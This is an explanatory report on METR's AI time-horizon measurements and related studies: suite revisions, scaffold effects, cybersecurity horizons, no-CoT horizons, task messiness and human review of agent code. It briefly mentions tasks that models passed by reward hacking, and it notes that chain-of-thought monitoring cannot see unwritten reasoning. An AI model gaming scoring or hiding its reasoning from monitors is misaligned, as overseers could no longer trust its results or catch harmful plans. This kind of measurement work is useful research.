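METR also removed 15 tasks, 13 from HCAST and two from RE-Bench, and changed another 53. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time and 13 got both. The changes addressed unclear instructions, scoring errors and tasks that were too easy to pass by reward hacking.

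TH1.1 kept 155 of the old tasks but left only 102 unchanged, and those 102 make up 45% of the new suite. If they include all 66 of the very short SWAA tasks, only 36 of the 162 longer tasks are the same as before, and the longer tasks are the ones that matter for recent models.

The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which brought the upper confidence limit for Opus 4.5's time horizon down to 2.3 times the estimate. But the number of those long tasks with human baselines fell from six to five, and their share fell from 43% to 16%. METR's confidence intervals treat every human time as exact, so adding tasks narrowed them whether or not anyone had timed the new ones. The new suite gave a better idea of how often Opus 4.5 succeeds on long tasks, but METR knew less about how long those tasks take people.

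### Old models, new time horizons

METR published new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. The table shows seven of them, in minutes. The two versions of GPT-4 date from March and November 2023.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
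| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR skipped the other 19 models for several reasons. Companies had withdrawn some, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold before they could use its tools. Others had been so far behind the best models when they came out that a new estimate was unlikely to affect the trend. METR only just managed to include the March version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, by running them on the new tasks before they were withdrawn.

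Most of the new estimates are inside the old confidence intervals. The November version of GPT-4 is an exception, since its new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower limit of 4.0. Large percentage changes are less surprising for early models like this one than for later ones. The suite has few tasks near the early models' horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for AI. A small change in a model's success rate can therefore change its horizon a lot.

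The revision also changed the relative sizes of the gains between models. On TH1, GPT-4's time horizon seemed to grow by more than half between the March and November 2023 versions, but on TH1.1 the two versions are nearly level. On TH1, the gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 (a factor of 2.1) was larger than the gain from o3 to GPT-5 (1.5). On TH1.1, the gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 (1.5) is the smaller of the two, and the gain from o3 to GPT-5 is 1.8.

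The TH1 and TH1.1 estimates differ less over the whole period. Opus 4.5's horizon is 54 times as long as the first GPT-4's on TH1 and 91 times as long on TH1.1, a difference of less than one doubling out of about six.

METR revised its estimates again in March, when it corrected its regularization mistake. The estimate for Opus 4.5 became 4 hours 53 minutes (293 minutes), close to the TH1 estimate of 289 minutes. This is a coincidence, because the TH1 estimate used the old tasks as well as the uncorrected fit.

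### Separating the software from the tasks

METR changed its evaluation software at the same time as the tasks. This software sets up each task, runs the agent and records the result. METR moved from Vivaria, which it developed in 2023, to Inspect, a widely used open-source program from the UK's AI Security Institute. The move also changed the scaffold and the wording of the prompts, either of which could affect how well a model did.

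To isolate this effect, METR ran five models on the old TH1 tasks with both programs. The time horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

All the Inspect estimates are well inside the Vivaria confidence intervals, but this is a weak test of whether the software affects the results. Those intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both sets of estimates used the same tasks, so a real software effect could easily have stayed within them.

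METR therefore also used *paired t-tests*. For each model, it took the success rate on a task under Vivaria and subtracted the success rate on the same task under Inspect. It then tested whether the average difference was further from zero than chance would explain. Because each comparison is within one task, the large differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR took this as reasonable evidence that GPT-4o and o3 are somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and perform slightly better with Vivaria's. Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by a larger percentage than o3's, but the difference in its performance between scaffolds was not statistically significant. Luck on the few tasks that take about two hours can shift a two-hour horizon by a third without much change in the average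 success rate.

In a second set of tests, METR compared the models' scores under the two programs task by task. Vivaria gave the higher average on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31. METR attributed this imbalance mainly to GPT-4o and o3. The difference was significant on only three tasks, and chance alone would produce about four among the 82 that differed, so there is little sign that Inspect broke particular tasks. METR also found no pattern among the tasks with the largest gaps.

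The two programs produced similar horizons on the new tasks: 6 minutes under Vivaria and 5 under Inspect for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates, and that most came from the new tasks and from random variation between runs.

It is hard to say how small the software's share of the change is for an individual model, because the answer depends on which change is counted first. If METR had changed o3's tasks first, the new tasks would have lengthened its horizon by 23%, from 94 to 116 minutes, and the switch to Inspect would have added another 3%. In the opposite order, Inspect would have shortened the horizon by 17% and the new tasks would then have lengthened it by 53%. Both orders end at 119 minutes. The March GPT-4 is a clearer case, because METR tested it on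 the new tasks with the old software, so Inspect had no part in its 35% drop.

### Choosing tasks without a fixed rule

METR had described its principles for selecting tasks in several places, including the 2025 paper and a call for outsiders to submit tasks, but none of these descriptions specified the mix of tasks. When METR announced TH1.1, it said the update had shown how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure performance on. It judged the new suite better overall, and thought the improvement justified slightly changing the quantity being estimated.

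Revising the task suite is worthwhile for anyone who wants the best current estimate, but it makes old and new estimates hard to compare. GPT-5's horizons of 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 minutes on the revised suite can both be right, because they are based on different sets of tasks. No single factor converts one version's estimates to the other's. Multiplying TH1 horizons by 1.55 gives the revised estimate for GPT-5, but it would give 13 minutes for the November GPT-4, whose revised estimate is 3.6 minutes.

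Models can therefore be compared reliably only if they were measured on the same version of the task suite. A forecast that takes its starting point from one version and its growth rate from another mixes two measurements, as does a claim that a new model beat a record set on the previous suite. METR reduced this problem by publishing both sets of estimates and the raw data, so others can repeat an old calculation on the new version.

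A written rule for selecting tasks would have made clear what the difference between the two suites meant, though it would not have made them equally hard. If METR had drawn both suites from a defined pool, such as all freelance programming jobs of a certain kind, any gap between them beyond sampling error would point to a measurement fault. Without such a pool, a gap can also mean that the suite now covers somewhat different work, and the results alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

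The lack of a rule could also introduce unintentional bias. People who extend a suite usually know which tasks are hard for current models, and they have a reason to look for more of them when the suite runs out. In 2025, METR criticised other benchmarks for including problems because models got them wrong. It has reported no such selection in TH1.1, and the added tasks were already part of HCAST. But as models improve, it gets harder to add useful tasks without considering whether the models can do them.

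### Running out of hard tasks

When METR announced TH1.1, it said that even the new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and that it was prioritizing evaluations for much stronger models. By early March, Cotra was calling the benchmark nearly saturated, which she said made it very hard to tell levels of capability apart. On 2 April, Lee suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete.

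Within four months of TH1.1's introduction, new models had reached the limit of what it could reliably measure. According to the update log on METR's results page, METR added Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February, GPT-5.4 on 10 April and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

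The limit is well below 30 hours, the length of the longest task, because even a large change in a strong model's horizon barely changes its results. With a slope of 0.6, a model whose horizon doubles from 16 to 32 hours would succeed on about three more of the suite's 31 long tasks, an increase of ten percentage points.

Chance can easily produce a difference of that size. If a model's true success rate on tasks like these is around 50%, the number it passes would typically vary by nearly three in either direction from one set of 31 tasks to another.

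METR's reported intervals are wide partly because they follow the convention of 95% coverage, as a commenter pointed out under the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*. With about 70% coverage, the interval for Opus 4.6 would run from roughly 8 to 28 hours instead of 5.3 to 66. That may be narrow enough for a rough forecast, but it is still too wide to compare one model with the next.

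The obvious remedy is to build longer tasks, and the same commenter wanted METR to say how hard that is. Someone replied that designing new tasks at scale is difficult, especially when they need long human baselines. They said several researcher-years had gone into HCAST and RE-Bench, and the baselines were still incomplete. They expected building and timing tasks to get exponentially harder from there.

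Paying people to baseline long tasks is expensive. Suppose METR wants three successful baselines for a 40-hour task, and half of all attempts fail after using the full time. At $80 an hour, the six attempts would cost $19,200 before bonuses. Thirty such tasks would cost $576,000, more than the high end of Rein's guess for all the HCAST baselines. METR would also have to find people with the right skills who could each spend a full working week on a single task.

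Even this would help only briefly. If horizons grow about sevenfold a year, as they did on TH1.1 from 2023, the suite's longest tasks would need to be about seven times as long after a year to exceed the best models' horizons by the same factor. Those tasks would take people more than 200 hours, or five working weeks. METR's estimates of task length become more attractive as tasks get longer, because an estimate costs about the same for a 200-hour task as for a two-hour one, but they also become harder to check.

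The reply under the LessWrong post added that longer tasks become less valid as well as more expensive, because most work that takes people 16 hours or more is not fully self-contained. An engineer on a two-week project talks to colleagues, finds out the plan was wrong and changes the goal. METR's rules exclude most of that, so a two-week task that satisfies them may be unusual among two-week projects, and success on it would reveal less about ordinary work than success on a ten-minute task does. The reply also argued that how much AI speeds people up matters more for AI's effects on the world than the time horizon does.

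### Harder tasks in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2, METR's second replacement, in their update of 20 November 2026. They assessed public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research and development. They kept the time-horizon measurement but added other kinds of evidence, including tasks that depend on judgement and have no automatic score.

Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. TH1.1 could not have supported such a result, since 27 hours is far above its 16-hour limit and close to the length of its longest task. Newsroom America describes the new tasks' lengths as estimated.

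To measure a 27-hour horizon properly, METR needs those tasks to extend well beyond 27 hours. If the slope is the same as on TH1.1, a model with that horizon would still pass one in five tasks that take people about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Tasks of that length would best test whether the model's success rate falls as the curve predicts, but they are also the hardest to time.

Using estimated task lengths need not make the measurement unreliable, as long as the errors are random. A single estimate is usually only accurate to within a factor of four, but the errors in 30 independent estimates would largely cancel, leaving a typical error of about 20% in the average. That is small compared with the other uncertainties in a horizon of this length.

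Adding more tasks would not shrink or reveal an error that the estimates share, such as a tendency among researchers to think that month-long projects take twice as long as they do. METR based its factor of four on tasks that people later finished within its eight-hour limit, so it is weak evidence of how well anyone can estimate a task of several weeks.

Item-response theory could rank the long tasks by how often models fail them, without relying on guesses about how long the tasks take people. Converting that ranking into hours would still require timing people on at least some of the tasks.

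Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with people. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested. In an optimization task, the goal is the best possible result, such as the fastest version of a program. Comparing scores suits these tasks better than measuring completion time, and it doesn't require pass marks like those on RE-Bench.

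This result can be consistent with a 27-hour time horizon, even though that horizon means the model fails half the time at tasks skilled people can do in 27 hours. People also fail at long tasks, and METR's human times exclude those failed attempts. A model with a 50% success rate on day-long tasks could therefore do better than most of the people who try them.

The direct comparison also has an advantage as models improve, because it only requires people to attempt the same task under the same conditions, and the task doesn't have to be so hard that models usually fail it. But the comparison stops being informative once models nearly always beat people, and it can't show how much better one model is than another unless the scores themselves have a clear meaning.

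Linking TH2 to the earlier plot is harder than linking TH1.1 to TH1 was. A model with a four-minute horizon, like the early versions of GPT-4, would pass fewer than 3% of 27-hour tasks, so running it on them would reveal almost nothing. TH1.1 is too easy for the newest models, which pass most of its tasks. Models from about GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 can best connect the two suites, because they do reasonably well on one without failing everything on the other. These models came out within about six months of each other, so any mismatch between the suites falls in a short stretch of the plot and could easily look like a change in the pace of progress.

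## Time horizons measured on other tasks and by other groups

If time horizons grew quickly only on METR's tasks, the trend might mostly reflect METR's choice of tasks. Other measurements can test this, but people use "replication" to describe three quite different exercises.

The easiest approach is to reanalyze METR's own data. At least half a dozen outsiders have done this with METR's published results. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 mid-length tasks, while Moss, and separately Nguyen and Fithian, use item-response models. A reanalysis can expose a poor curve fit, but it inherits any flaws in the tasks and human completion times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page takes its figures directly from METR, so it isn't a separate measurement.

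METR has also applied its time-horizon method to existing benchmarks, and outside groups have applied it to cybersecurity and to questions that models answer without written reasoning. Most of these studies estimate how long the tasks take humans instead of measuring it.

The strongest check would come from an independent group that assembled its own tasks, timed people on them and ran the models itself. Such checks are rare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, comes closest, and it has timed people on just over a third of its tasks.

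### The check on SWE-bench Verified

METR first measured time horizons on other tasks in the 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues combined models' reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, with annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take.

Time horizons again grew exponentially from late 2023 through 2024, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the annotators underestimated how long bugs take to fix, especially the easiest ones.

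The six bugs that METR gave its baseliners allow a rough estimate of this effect. The baseliners' geometric mean time was 33 minutes on the four bugs that annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes, and about two and a half hours, or 4.5 times as long, on the two estimated at one to four hours. If the annotators had in mind 15 minutes for the shorter bugs and two hours for the longer ones, their ratio was 8, and converting their estimates to the baseliners' scale would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to about 97. If they had in mind seven and a half minutes for the shorter bugs, the doubling time would be about 130 days. The annotators' errors could explain most of the difference, but six bugs are too few to be sure.

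### Nine benchmarks without new baseliners

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, in fields from mathematics to self-driving. It hired no new baseliners and took human times from whatever was available:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Average of two experts' recorded times |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's own times on 28 questions |
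| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | The exam's three-hour limit, divided among 15 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | Kwa's typical times when preparing for job interviews |
| OSWorld | Using a computer through its screen | Length of human demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance, at assumed speeds of 30 and 60 mph |

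Many benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model, which isn't enough to estimate both a time horizon and a slope. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its own suite and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

This shortcut works well for middling scores but badly for high ones. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 5 minutes and half take 20, and a model scores 60%. With METR's average slope of about 0.87, the model's horizon is 17 minutes, and with a slope twice as steep it is 14. If the model scores 95%, the same two slopes give 5.9 hours and 75 minutes. METR saw this problem on LiveCodeBench, where the shortcut overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini because the true slope is much steeper than the assumed one. On METR's own suite, the shortcut's estimates were always within a factor of two of the full method's and usually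 within 25%.

The software, mathematics and science benchmarks gave horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite fell in the middle of this group. On OSWorld and WebArena, where models operate software and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. They grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind. Awkward tools for controlling the computer may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld researchers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they sampled, often after the model had planned the right steps.

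Tesla's self-driving software improved most slowly. METR counted each *disengagement*, when the driver takes over, as a failure. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by the natural log of 2, so a car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a horizon of 69 minutes. When METR announced the study, it gave a median doubling time of about four months across the benchmarks, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months, but the study itself gives about 20 months for Tesla. METR thinks Tesla is probably far behind Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data.

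No benchmark showed growth clearly slower than exponential. As on METR's own suite, a uniform error in the human times would not affect this result. The choice of benchmarks is a bigger concern. METR notes that people may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, and that automatic scoring makes it easier for companies to train for those benchmarks. The study also provides little evidence about progress where AI is still weak, because few of its benchmarks had short horizons. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are almost absent from the benchmarks.

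### Video questions, where length barely matters

METR left a benchmark out of its main results when it considered the link between task length and success too weak for a time horizon to be the right measure. This applied if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

Video-MME failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, longer than any of the videos.

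One possible explanation was that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. To test this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Each doubling in the length of those parts lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that the number of reasoning steps doesn't grow with the footage, because the questions stay about the same length. People can also skip ahead, so the length of a video is a poor estimate of how long a person needs to answer.

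LiveCodeBench had the opposite problem. AI did so much worse on its hard puzzles than on its easy ones that, if success fell with task length at METR's usual rate, the hard puzzles would have to take people about 40 times as long. METR had assumed they took five times as long, so it concluded that they are probably difficult in ways other than length.

### Offensive cybersecurity

Outside METR, most work on time horizons has concerned offensive cybersecurity, which means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a self-funded project, made the first of these measurements, using 552 tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks ranged from single commands to competition problems that took experts a day.

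Peters found that the horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019 and that the best models of mid-2025 had reached six minutes. METR estimated a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which Peters also tested. Part of the gap may come from the people used for comparison. For the 40 hardest tasks, Peters mostly used "first blood" times, the time the first team in a competition took to solve the problem. These elite teams are probably much faster than METR's baseliners, which would shorten the measured horizon.

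Peters estimated the human times for the other tasks, mostly with help from an AI model, and listed this first among the study's limitations. Each model had only one attempt per task, which may be why the small o4-mini outperformed o3. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025), a plan for a larger study, Peters added that all the longer tasks had come from competitions, which cover only a narrow part of real offensive work.

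*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) took its human times from teams in a hacking competition. It shows how the horizon changes with the share of top teams counted as experts.

Peters's work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, as Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*. Lyptus published the larger study in 2026. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) reports that the study used seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten security professionals helped calibrate. The time horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours, above both trend lines.

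The long-run doubling time is almost twice as long as in Peters's first study, and much of the change comes from the weakest model. If horizons doubled every five months and reached six minutes in June 2025, GPT-2's horizon in 2019 would have been less than a tenth of a second, shorter than any task in the study. Lyptus's chart starts at 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Trends since 2024 avoid this problem because they don't depend on the timing of tasks that take a few seconds.

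The measured horizon also depends on how many tokens a model may use. Lyptus normally allowed two million per task. The Decoder reports that with ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, with no change to the model.

### The UK government's estimates

AISI published its own results in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite and used expert estimates for the rest. Its main measure is the 80% horizon for models run with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

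In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also used METR's results to calculate the doubling time of the 80% horizon over roughly the same period, which came to 4.2 months. This is the best independent evidence that METR's recent trend isn't specific to its own tasks and baseliners, though the period is short and covers few models.

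Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above AISI's trend and reached the limit of its task suite. Only six tasks in the suite take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI had few human timings for these six tasks, so, like METR, it is least certain about human times for the tasks that most affect the newest models' results.

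Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable but understates what they can do. It may also understate the pace of progress, because AISI found that recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do.

| Study | Human times | Success rate | Best measured horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Competition times for 40 of 552 tasks, estimates for the rest | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months since 2019 |
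| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 50% | 3.2 hours, or 10.5 with more tokens | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI, 2026 | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest | 80% | Newest models too strong for the suite | 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026 |

### Answering without written reasoning

The cybersecurity studies let models work step by step as agents. Another group asked how hard a task models can do when they must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. This matters for safety because developers often read a model's written reasoning, its *chain of thought*, to see whether it is planning something harmful. They can't check unwritten reasoning this way.

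*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) summarises results from 43 benchmarks. Without chain-of-thought reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Agents' horizons have recently grown much faster, so a large part of their progress may depend on their ability to write, use tools and correct themselves.

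*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up on the same tasks, soon cast doubt on the slow trend. It estimates the newer OpenAI model's horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Going from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 would take two to four years at the old rate.

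However, GPT-6 Astra had nearly saturated the tasks, and few of them were long enough to show where it starts to fail. The researchers compensated by assuming the suite also contained some benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours, so the estimate depends partly on tasks nobody ran. They do cite a separate AISI estimate of 30 minutes, for mathematics alone, which is consistent with theirs.

### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

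Nearly all of these measurements use problems whose answers can be checked against a key or a test. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead asked workers to judge AI output on tasks from their own occupations. The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each job. GPT-4 selected the tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 wrote short, self-contained examples of each.

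The researchers had 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 respond in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the responses from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 O\*NET tasks.

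Models produced acceptable work 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. Making a task ten times longer cut the odds of success by about a quarter, which would lower a 60% success rate to 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, a tenfold increase in length cut the odds by about two thirds, which would lower 60% to 34%.

They call the steep pattern a "crashing wave", because a small improvement in AI suddenly brings a range of task lengths within reach. The flat pattern is a "rising tide", in which models gradually get better at short and long tasks together. Newer models' curves were higher than older models' curves but had almost the same slope.

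At any fixed success rate, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. Clark took the first version of the study, from April, as support for the broad trend METR had found. But Mertens and colleagues distrust their own doubling time because it depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. Their curve is so flat that a gain of about two percentage points in success rate doubles the time horizon. The same yearly improvement on the steeper curve fitted to METR's data would give a doubling time of about 11 months.

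The horizons are just as unstable. Clark quotes the April version as finding that the best models of mid-2024 succeeded half the time on tasks of three to four hours. In the July version, those models succeed 60% of the time on 90-minute tasks, and its flat slope implies a 50% horizon of more than 40 hours. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

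Random errors in the workers' time estimates would help explain why the curve is so flat, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR. METR's figures for its own researchers' guesses imply a typical error of about a factor of two. METR's shortest tasks also seem to explain little of the difference, since leaving them out hardly changed METR's slope. Mertens and colleagues think a more important reason may be that METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, while many office tasks have no single right answer.

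The curve was almost as flat for computing and mathematical occupations as for the whole sample, so the subject matter alone can't be the explanation. The format of the tasks may matter more. Each prompt contained all the information needed, so a model didn't have to open files, search for facts or talk to colleagues, which can take up much of a person's time on a long task. Raters also judged finished text instead of testing whether it worked, and a subtle mistake in a week's worth of analysis is easier to miss than a program that crashes.

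These tasks would fail the test METR set in its study of nine benchmarks, which required that doubling a task's length multiply the odds of failure by at least 1.28. For these tasks, the factor was only about 1.08. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant link between task length and success in 11 of the 22 groups of occupations, including legal work and healthcare support. A time horizon for such work would mostly reflect small differences in the slope, so success rates at fixed task lengths are a better measure of progress.

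## Messy tasks and work that tests cannot score

METR's suite includes only work that a program can score, and Kwa and colleagues list other ways in which its tasks are easier than real jobs. No task involves working with or against another autonomous agent. Few require the agent to use a scarce resource carefully, and few punish a single mistake, partly because tasks that did would have made the human baselines more expensive. In most tasks, the environment changes only when the agent acts on it.

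These simplifications probably make time horizons longer than they would be for ordinary work. They distort the trend only if models improve at a different rate on ordinary work.

### The 16 messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues read records of failed attempts and found that agents did badly when they had no quick way to check whether a solution worked. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required agents to work out a hidden function, with a penalty for every test of it. In 16 of the 32 failed o1 attempts they sampled, the model gave up early and submitted either nonsense or an answer it had not checked. Agents were also slow to look for information. In one task, they had a guide to an unfamiliar programming interface but typically guessed at commands and opened the guide only after an error.

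To measure how much such features matter, two contractors and a researcher checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 properties. A task's *messiness* score is the number of these properties it has.

| Factor | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | It comes from a real problem or represents a complete real task, and nobody has simplified it |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something scarce, such as a fixed number of guesses |
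| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily get back to the starting point |
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak professional might well do permanent damage in the first half of the work |
| Changing environment | Things that matter change even if the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | The agent can't easily tell whether its own actions produced an effect |
| Scoring not fully automatic | A person does some of the scoring, or the scoring program doesn't check every rule |
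| Unstated purpose | An answer can meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| Unclear scoring | The agent doesn't know enough about the scoring to choose the best approach |
| Opponents | Another agent or program exploits mistakes |
| No way to check | The task doesn't provide a way to test an answer |
| Real-time coordination | The agent has to work with others or manage several processes at once |
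| Self-modification | The agent has to change its own code or make itself a new tool |
| Self-improvement | The agent has to make itself permanently better at many tasks |
| Information seeking | The agent has to find out things it couldn't have known beforehand |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

By these definitions, the 56-minute data-conversion task in HCAST would probably score very low. Its files don't change, and the agent can start again at any time and test its work against the examples. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Tasks in the suite average 3.2, and none scores above 8.

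Models did worse on messier HCAST tasks than the tasks' lengths would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that remained after allowing for length.

METR's success curve can convert this effect into task length. With the average slope on the original suite, success would drop from 50% to 42% if a task took people about 45% longer. If the same effect continued above a messiness score of 8, a research paper scoring 9 would be as hard for AI as a task of average messiness that takes people nine times as long. For a paper scoring 15, the factor would be about 80. If time horizons doubled every seven months, models would reach these two tasks roughly two and four years later than equally long tasks of average messiness. No data support the calculation for scores above 8, so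 it shows only that messiness could matter a great deal.

The effect may also be smaller than 8 points. Kwa and colleagues chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, a selection they describe as somewhat adversarial. They warn that the score may exaggerate the effect of messiness and may work less well for much older or newer models.

In one experiment, o1 did better on a messier version of a task. The task was to find a fact in a collection of research papers. The messier version had random numbers for folder names, meaningless file names such as "final", and instructions that no longer said which report to search. It took human baseliners 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the report was actually called the "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the wrong name, found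 nothing and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely and found the report more often.

### Progress on the messier half

Kwa and colleagues then divided the tasks into a less messy group and a messier one. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers found no sign that progress in the messier group had levelled off or was much slower.

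Witkin points out in Transformer that none of the models METR had then tested had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. This is partly because the messier tasks also tend to take people longer. Progress could still be rapid, since a constant penalty for messiness wouldn't change the doubling time.

Equal gains in percentage points could mean that time horizons grew faster on the messier tasks, where success rates started lower. Going from 5% to 45% multiplies the odds of success by about 15, while going from 30% to 70% multiplies them by about 5. METR's comparison is therefore reasonable evidence against slower progress on messier tasks, within the range of messiness it covers.

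That range is narrow. With an average score of 3.2, the messier half must include many tasks far tidier than writing a research paper. All the tasks are also scored automatically and none involves another autonomous agent, so the comparison can't show whether models are getting better at satisfying a human reviewer or coordinating with colleagues. It mostly reflects other kinds of mess, such as unfamiliar constraints or having no way to check an answer.

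### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

METR addressed part of this gap by having people judge code that had already been scored automatically. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 real issues from two open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. One issue asked for a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji made of several characters.

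The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple scaffold. METR automatically scored its code with the tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions. The agent couldn't see these tests. METR staff then picked one attempt per issue at random and judged whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work. They excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online, which left 15 to review.

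The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points), close to the 43% that METR's success curve for the model predicts for 1.3-hour tasks. Judged by the tests alone, these issues were about as hard as METR's own tasks of the same length, but none of the 15 solutions that METR reviewed was ready to use.

| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
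|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Important parts not covered by new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every solution had at least three of the five problems. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a solution acceptable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Even 26 minutes is about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the whole job. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the original developers didn't make them.

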